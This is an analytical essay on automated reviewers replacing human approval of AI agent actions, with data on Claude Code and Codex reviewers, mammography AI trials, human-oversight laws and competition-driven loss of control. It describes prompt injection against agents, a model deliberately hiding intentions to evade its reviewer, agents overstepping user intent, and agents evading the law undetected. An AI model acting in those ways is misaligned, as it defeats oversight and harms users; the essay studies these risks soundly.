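Much of the appeal of an AI reviewer is that it costs less than a human one. In the first section's example, a human check on an agent that errs once in 2,000 actions cost $1 and prevented an average loss of 25 cents. An automated reviewer that caught the same half of the errors would be worth using at any price below 25 cents. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated reviewer that typically decided in about three seconds and cost at most two cents for a whole coding task.

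### What the reviewer sees and decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in three steps, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad permissions, such as the "python" rule, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check. It then allows most file reading and most editing inside the project's folder. Finally, it sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the reviewer, which is a separate model.

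The reviewer reads the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that Claude has opened. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removes the contents because they may include hostile instructions. As a result, when Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked the name up or invented it. By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's documentation.

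By default, Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the company, changing a live product, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and running a deletion command when it can't tell what would be deleted. It also stops Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, so in this case the automated check helps preserve human review.

A block doesn't usually interrupt the user. Claude receives the reviewer's reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Users of either product can authorise a blocked action. In Codex, the authorisation covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

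Easy retries matter because most blocks are probably mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and 83 percent of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 10,000 actions the reviewer would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones.

The 83 percent comes from only 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped in real work, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 70 to 91 percent. The reviewer makes a quick first decision, then reasons at more length only about the actions that decision would block. The quick decision alone missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions, compared with 17 percent for the two steps together, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Anthropic gave up some safety to spare users false alarms, a trade similar to the one a tired person makes when she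 approves a prompt to get on with her work.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

In Trębacz and colleagues' count for Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The user therefore had 3 questions to answer instead of 720.

Real dangerous actions are rare, so OpenAI tested the reviewer on artificial ones. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of actions in which an over-eager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, it denied 99.3 percent of the resulting attempts to run hostile code or send data out. The rate was 90.2 percent with destructive deletions and data tampering included, although OpenAI considers most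 of the extra misses too minor to block. In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1 percent of dangerous runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected at least one action in it.

These results allow a rough guess at what the reviewer lets through. If all 7 denials were correct and it catches 90.3 percent of dangerous requests in real use, it would miss about 0.75 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions, or 75 per million. This excludes any harm the agent does inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

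Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. OpenAI's testers got it to approve commands it should have refused, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer certainty. The reviewer also isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which might make a request that looks harmless or do its damage without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI says this risk needs other methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

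### Did less harm get through?

The best evidence would compare the damage users suffer with an automated reviewer to the damage they suffer when they approve actions themselves, and Anthropic offered such a comparison in August 2026. A model graded Claude Code sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer.

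The gap is large, but the percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic published the shares but not the number of sessions used to calculate them.

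Users also chose their own mode, and careful users may keep manual approval for dangerous work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, turns auto mode off when Claude is working on production infrastructure, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers. Serious harm can happen there, so if many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm whoever approves the actions. On the other hand, auto mode sessions probably contain more actions each, so a comparison per action could favour auto mode even more.

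The 2.4 percent may also be unreliable because a model did the grading. When Anthropic examined its reviewer's misses in March, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A grader with the same weakness would count the harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4 percent. Language models may also favour work that resembles their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) lists this risk among its limitations because it used Claude models to judge reviews by Claude models. The answer would be more trustworthy if people graded a random sample of all sessions without knowing the mode.

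Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with artificial cases for two weeks. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09 percent succeeded without the reviewer, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. OpenAI's reviewer lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 to 5.8 percent, and OpenAI has since updated it.

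In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps, as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many of the users who gain it won't be programmers. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan, although organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Users can switch back, but if they behave like the people in Bambauer and Risch's survey, many will keep the default.

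### One radiologist instead of two

Medicine has better evidence about handing over a check, because researchers can assign patients at random and find out later what the check missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

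The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 percent with AI. If workload means the number of readings, about 88 percent of mammograms must have had a single reader, since dropping the second reader for everyone would have cut it by 50 percent. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and didn't significantly increase false alarms.

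Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The 12 percent difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, with a limit of 20 percent more interval cancers. AI narrowly met that limit, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

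Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. It is calculated as

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This means a harmless cancer found at screening raises sensitivity as much as a deadly one. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. That may well be right, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women avoided serious illness.

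A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so its results support replacing the second human check with AI, but not the only one. ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, also tested AI without a radiologist. AI alone found about 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists did, a difference small enough to be chance, while AI paired with one radiologist found about 4 percent more. Permission prompts are harder to hand over to AI in two respects. A missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, but nobody routinely goes back to look for dangerous commands that a reviewer allowed. The reviewer may also face a hacker or a deceptive model trying to get a command approved, which isn't a problem when reading mammograms.

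### Adding a person to a better machine

Keeping a person as well as the AI can make decisions worse, even though it seems the cautious choice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

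Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One experiment found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each task. On their own, people correctly identified 55 percent of fake hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they reached 69 percent, which was still worse than the AI alone. For pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

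These experiments predate today's agents, and they mostly measured average performance, which can hide a rare disaster. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision and could replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. A person who can only veto actions the automated reviewer has allowed can't let through an action the reviewer blocked, though she can still waste time by vetoing harmless actions. The danger Vaccaro and colleagues found applies more to users who overrule a block.

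### Similar models may miss the same things

If one reviewer misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions and a second misses a share m₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂

Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of bad actions would together miss only 1 percent if their misses were independent. But if they miss the same actions, the pair still misses 10 percent. The same problem arises when the agent and its reviewer are similar models, because the reviewer may accept the agent's mistake as correct.

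Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or if both were highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. People would then be relying on AI reviewers most when the reviewers' errors were most similar to the agents'. Both studies used older models and exam-like questions, so they don't show how often a reviewer repeats an agent's mistake about a command.

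One reply is that a reviewer can have a different task and different information from the agent, even if both use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish a job will treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their reviewer better information. Their system runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, reports the changes to the reviewer, and undoes them if the reviewer objects. They tested it on pairs of tasks with identical commands, where a tool did hidden damage in one task and was harmless in the other. The report reduced how often the reviewer wrongly blocked the harmless version from 62 percent to 1 percent, and less damage got through as well. The method can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, such as an email.

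Human checks aren't fully independent of AI checks either. Anthropic's testers refused 15 percent of the planted commands that its AI reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so some commands seem to be hard for both people and AI to catch. A fixed rule, such as a ban on deleting a certain folder, is less likely to share a model's blind spots, but it covers only dangers somebody foresaw.

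### Who answers for the decision?

When an automated reviewer approves an action that destroys a customer's data, no person has decided to take that action. The usual reply is that the person who set the agent to work is responsible for everything it does. Kunsman accepts this, telling Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and checks each action himself when the trade-off worries him.

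That arrangement is fair to an engineer who understands the commands and chose to delegate them. It is less fair to someone who got auto mode by default and can't judge the commands herself. The vendor decides how strict the reviewer is, and it gains when the agent runs without interruption, while the user bears much of the loss from a harmful command the reviewer misses. The first section's rule implies that a vendor in this position may check too little, though a widely reported disaster would hurt the vendor too.

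Manual approval often doesn't settle responsibility well, either. A person who clicked "approve" on a command she didn't understand made the decision only in a formal sense. An automated reviewer can at least leave a better record than a click, which doesn't show what the person was thinking. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, so an investigator may be able to see what information the reviewer had and why it approved an action. But some person or company still has to be liable so that anyone harmed can be compensated.

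### Tired people and well-supported people

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This is a low standard, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The non-programmers in Yan's experiment, who had few prompts and clear descriptions, did about as well as an automated reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their AI reviewer a report on what a command would change, and such a report might help a human reviewer just as much.

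An automated reviewer could also help people by leaving them fewer decisions. Someone who gets 3 questions instead of 720 has time to think about each. But those 3 are about actions the reviewer has already stopped, so that person never sees the ones it wrongly allowed. A company could have a rested expert examine a random sample of approved actions, but a small sample would probably miss the dangerous ones. On the rough estimate above, about one approval in 950 would be dangerous, so a sample of 100 would have only a 10 percent chance of including any.

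Supporters of replacement can reply that most people will never get such good conditions. Cigna's doctors had 1.2 seconds per claim, and a programmer running four agents has little more patience. For them, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is a tired person or no check at all. The MASAI trial is stronger evidence for replacement, because it compared AI-supported reading with pairs of trained radiologists and the AI-supported reading did no worse. But a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial.

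The evidence on code review is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts didn't rise as automated reviewers took on most of the changes. But in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that open-source projects merged 45 percent of pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68 percent of those on which only people had. They conclude that automated reviewers should assist people instead of replacing them. The figures don't prove this, since people may not comment on changes they have no interest in merging, and a reviewer that stops bad code would also lower the merge rate.

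Some of the most enthusiastic users of automated review still keep certain decisions for themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all the code he writes. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out. At Garner Health, a platform manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for an article promoting the product, so they may not be typical, but they didn't have to describe what they don't trust it to do.

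## Do legal requirements keep a human in the decision?

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, so a company can't leave those decisions entirely to an automated reviewer or skip the check. The main laws of this kind cover decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, keeps a job or has an operation paid for. They don't generally apply to a programmer approving an agent's commands.

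### Europe's limits on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan would count. A company may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

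A company can therefore involve a human in every decision, or use an exception and involve one only when someone objects. The second option costs much less because most people never object.

European data protection authorities said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that a company cannot escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the computer proposes. They count a person's involvement only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

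The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA declined to explain the score in detail and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as making the decision.

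After this ruling, Article 22 still applies if a clerk makes the final decision but turns down nearly everyone with a low score. But the court did not define "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten could argue that Article 22 applies or that it doesn't.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

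Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is identifying people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exemptions from this rule for some police and border work.

### California's laws for insurers and employers

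California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also covers reviews after treatment, so an insurer whose doctors signed denials without opening the files, as Cigna's reportedly did, would struggle to comply. However, many large employers fund their staff's health plans themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

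In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision and must tell the employee in writing that this happened. The same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment (PYMNTS, *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*).

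### When a court asked what the humans did

Courts need evidence to judge whether human reviewers really decide, and the company usually holds most of it. Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. Uber said that its staff had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to demonstrate meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

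The appeal court asked Uber to show that its reviewers' involvement was real, instead of asking the drivers to prove that it wasn't. Patients suing Cigna had no such advantage and depended on records that reporters had obtained. The judge in their case was interpreting their insurance plans, not a statute on human involvement.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22. If the fine stands, Uber will pay enough to employ 1,000 reviewers at €60,000 a year for nearly 14 years. Penalties of that size could make real human review cheaper than risking a fine, but only for companies that expect a regulator to investigate them.

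### Later deadlines and looser duties

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions by machine alone without needing one of the three exceptions. The stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People must still be able to learn about a decision, contest it and have a human intervene. The government wanted to make automation easier to use and estimated that the whole Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

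Britain has thus largely replaced human involvement before a decision with access to a human afterwards. This may help a borrower who knows that the computer has confused her with someone else, but it helps less if she has no idea why her application was refused. The Act does, however, define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a test that was previously only in guidance.

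The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The stated reason is to have technical standards and other support in place first, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought a delay was inevitable because the old deadline was practically impossible to meet.

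There is a fair reason to delay the Article 14 duties, since a company can't easily tell what "effectively" overseeing a system requires until somebody writes a standard. But for most systems already in use on the starting date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. A hiring system introduced in 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that it would have had to meet under the original timetable.

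Another part of the Omnibus would amend Article 22. At present, a company's claim that it had to automate a decision in order to perform a contract is weaker if a human could have made the decision equally well. The European Commission proposed that the automation could count as necessary even then. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

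In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's amendments to past disputes, according to netzpolitik.org. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though a person could have decided. Companies could also have refused some requests for personal data if workers wanted the data as evidence in an employment dispute. Allowing these refusals could do more to hide token human reviews, because drivers used such requests to find out how Uber's systems treated them.

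The amendment to Article 22 may not survive in that form. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise among member states had dropped it. A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, but an explanatory passage still appears to let a company automate a decision that a human could make. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and Parliament agree.

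California's firing law also became narrower before it passed. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025. That version would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

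### Green's case against requiring oversight

Strict rules won't help if people can't provide the required oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions made without a human, some emphasized that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required the human's role to be meaningful. Green argued that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence contradicts this. People who receive an algorithm's advice often accept its errors, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong.

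He also argued that such a policy can do more harm than good. It reassures the public that somebody will catch the errors, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have struggled to defend. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to be watching, not on the vendor or the managers who chose the system.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, even though its maker kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It also required a written warning about the program's limitations, but it didn't require evidence that judges who read the warning would give the score the right weight.

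Green's claim that oversight policies cause agencies to adopt bad algorithms has much weaker support than his claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms. An agency that wants to save money might buy the same software without the policy and justify it another way.

As an alternative, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review it and decide whether the agency may go ahead. For example, an agency could plant wrong recommendations among old cases with known outcomes and count how many its officials catch. If they caught few, the agency couldn't claim that their oversight is a safeguard.

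### What defenders of the rules can answer

Green mostly judges oversight by whether it improves decisions, but people may want a human for other reasons. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price also criticise badly designed rules, but they point out that a human can give reasons, take responsibility or treat the person affected with dignity. A fired worker may value a hearing even if it rarely changes the result. This is a good reason to require a conversation with someone who knows the case, but not a signature from someone who has never opened the file, which offers no more dignity than a computer's decision.

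Lawmakers acknowledged human fallibility in Article 14 of the AI Act, where they mention automation bias by name and expect overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since people can't easily notice their attention slipping. Johann Laux argued in 2023 for institutions that don't simply trust overseers to be reliable, for instance by having several people decide together or by appointing overseers for limited periods. These ideas are sensible, but the AI Act requires little of the kind outside face matching and similar identification.

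The Uber case is a better answer to Green because it shows how a requirement that often fails can still be useful if somebody can challenge the failures. Article 22 didn't ensure that a competent person considered the drivers' cases, but it gave the drivers a reason to go to court and forced Uber to explain what its reviewers did. If the law had allowed automatic deactivation, the quality of the reviews wouldn't have mattered.

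Green's alternative has drawbacks too. A small town may be unable to afford the tests, and usually nobody has tested the human process that the algorithm would replace. If only the new process has to be tested, a bad old one may stay in place. A legislature could meet both objections by requiring proof only when the stakes are high, and by comparing the new process with the old one instead of with perfection. Green wrote about governments, so for private insurers and employers, a regulator would have to take the role he gives the public.

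### How to tell real review from a signature

A law could set a minimum time per case or limit how many cases one reviewer may handle. Either would rule out 1.2-second denials. But reviewers can let the time pass, so time records are better evidence that a review was impossibly fast than that it was careful.

Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system without being penalized for it. UnitedHealth's managers reportedly wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of a computer's projection. Staff held to such a target don't have that authority, even if their job descriptions say they do. California's privacy regulations, which businesses must apply to automated decisions from January 2027, come close to this standard. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority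 to change the decision.

Regulators could ask how often reviewers overrule the system. A rate of zero over thousands of cases would be suspicious, but otherwise the figure is as ambiguous as the approval rate for permission prompts. Planting errors is a better test because it measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. A large insurer could spread 50 planted errors among its reviewers and require them to catch at least 34 in total. Reviewers who catch half of all errors would pass less than 1 percent of the time, while reviewers who catch 80 percent would pass more than 98 percent of the time. The pooled result could hide a few careless reviewers, and a small employer wouldn't have enough cases to run the test.

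None of this will change what companies do unless breaking the rule costs more than following it. Let c be the cost of a proper review, as in the first section, F the penalty for skipping it, and r the chance of having to pay. A company that cares only about money will do the review if

r × F > c

### California's firing law under these tests

SB 947 requires the employer to "direct a human to corroborate the decision", but it sets no minimum time for doing so, no limit on caseloads, and no training or seniority requirements for the human.

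The law is stronger on the reviewer's authority. If she concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. On paper, this gives her a veto, but she may worry about her own job if she uses the veto often. The law bans retaliation against employees who help to enforce it, which might protect her, but it doesn't mention reviewers.

The wording of the reviewer's task is a bigger weakness. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the law required an "independent investigation". The final law lets her corroborate the decision using the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a worker for being slow, but his scanner was faulty. If the reviewer checks the scanner's records, they will support the recommendation. She would have to speak to the worker or his supervisor to discover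 the fault, and the law permits this but doesn't require it.

Employers don't have to measure how often reviewers disagree or how many errors they catch. The notice to the employee must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, but that statement doesn't show whether the reviewer investigated for a day or only clicked a button.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour and costs $60, an employer saves money by skipping it unless it expects to pay the penalty in at least 12 percent of cases. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which would lower that threshold, but the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors would have to find the violations first.

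The law's strongest feature is its burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This resembles what the Amsterdam court expected of Uber. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination. The omission is apparently an editing mistake, since the earlier version listed all three, but an employer's lawyer could argue that the burden doesn't shift when an employee is fired.

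Employers can also dispute whether the duty to corroborate applies, because the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes. A manager who glances at a performance review before following the software's recommendation might claim to have relied on both equally. The law covers employees but not independent contractors, so it probably wouldn't protect most Uber drivers in California.

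The Labor Commissioner could fill some of these gaps when investigating a complaint by asking how long the reviewer spent, what she looked at and whether she had ever rejected a recommendation. But SB 947 doesn't require employers to keep records of this.

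## Does competition force companies to drop human oversight?

Even a company that wants to keep human review may give it up if its rivals do. The argument is that human review makes a company slower or more expensive, so a rival that skips it can offer much the same product sooner or for less. Customers can't see which company reviews its work, so they choose by speed and price. The careful company then loses business until it cuts its own review or shrinks.

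Human review takes time and costs money, and customers can hardly tell how carefully a company checks its work, since the company's own records often don't show it. It is less certain that rivals gain much by skipping review. A company that releases a tax program once a year won't lose customers over a two-day review, but a company whose competitors release something new every week might. It is also hard to identify a company that shrank because it was too careful, since companies lose business for many reasons.

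Companies also cut human review without pressure from rivals. Cigna saved money by having doctors sign denials in batches, and it could have saved as much with no competitors. A decline in human review therefore doesn't show that competition caused it.

### Three accounts of how people lose control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is best at goals that can be measured quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, because it works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. He expects institutions to hand more decisions to systems that pursue such goals, because human reasoning can't compete with trial and error on that scale. A police force could then lower reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it, and anyone who checked the figures would see an improvement. In his account,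 people can lose control even if they keep every checkpoint. Competition matters mainly when somebody tries to stop handing over decisions, because a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it. In the comments on his post, he wrote that in his median outcome, people make AI systems follow human intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

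Competition is more central to the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only three conditions, all of which AI systems will meet: they differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. In his hypothetical story, people check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without having to correct it. Companies that resist this change lose to their competitors.

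Competition also affects which AI systems spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. If Hendrycks is right, competition removes human oversight while spreading the AI systems that most need it.

But selection favours whatever traits are rewarded, so law-abiding agents will spread instead if companies lose enough money when their agents break the law. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some economic reasons to make AI safer, but thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them. As evidence, he points to the move from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to modern systems whose reasoning they can't. That move shows that developers accepted less understanding in return for better performance, but not that a company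 loses customers by employing reviewers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. In their account, companies that keep strict human oversight will face a "significant competitive disadvantage", so companies will hand more decisions to AI. People will then gradually lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system is selfish or malfunctions. The companies that profit can spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion in their favour.

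The three accounts imply different remedies. The problems Christiano describes would mostly go away if AI systems reliably did what people intended. Kulveit and colleagues think that wouldn't be enough, because every system could do what it was asked while institutions drifted away from what people want. Hendrycks wants developers to design safer systems and also wants institutions that change what competition rewards.

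### Two firms with the same temptation

An example with invented numbers shows how two firms can both drop human review even though both would be better off keeping it. Each firm sells the same AI service and earns $10 million a year before paying for review. Careful human review costs each firm $3 million a year and catches every serious error. A firm that cuts review while its rival keeps it can deliver faster, and takes $2 million of business from the rival. The errors of a firm that cuts review also cost the industry $6 million a year in lost trust. Customers can't tell which firm is careless, so each firm loses $3 million of that.

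The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 2, B earns 9 |
| A cuts review | A earns 9, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B keeps review, A earns $9 million by cutting it and $7 million by keeping it. If B cuts review, A earns $4 million by cutting it and $2 million by keeping it. Either way, A earns $2 million more by cutting, and so does B. Both therefore cut review and earn $4 million each, although each would have earned $7 million if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A single owner of both firms would keep review, because it would earn $14 million instead of $8 million.

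Let c be the cost of review, g the business that a firm wins or holds on to by cutting it, and x the part of the loss from its own errors that the firm bears itself. The firm keeps review if

x > c + g

Here x is 3 and c + g is 5, where g is the term added to the first section's rule to account for competition. More competitors make the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost trust. If six firms shared it equally, x would be only 1.

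### What would make both firms keep review

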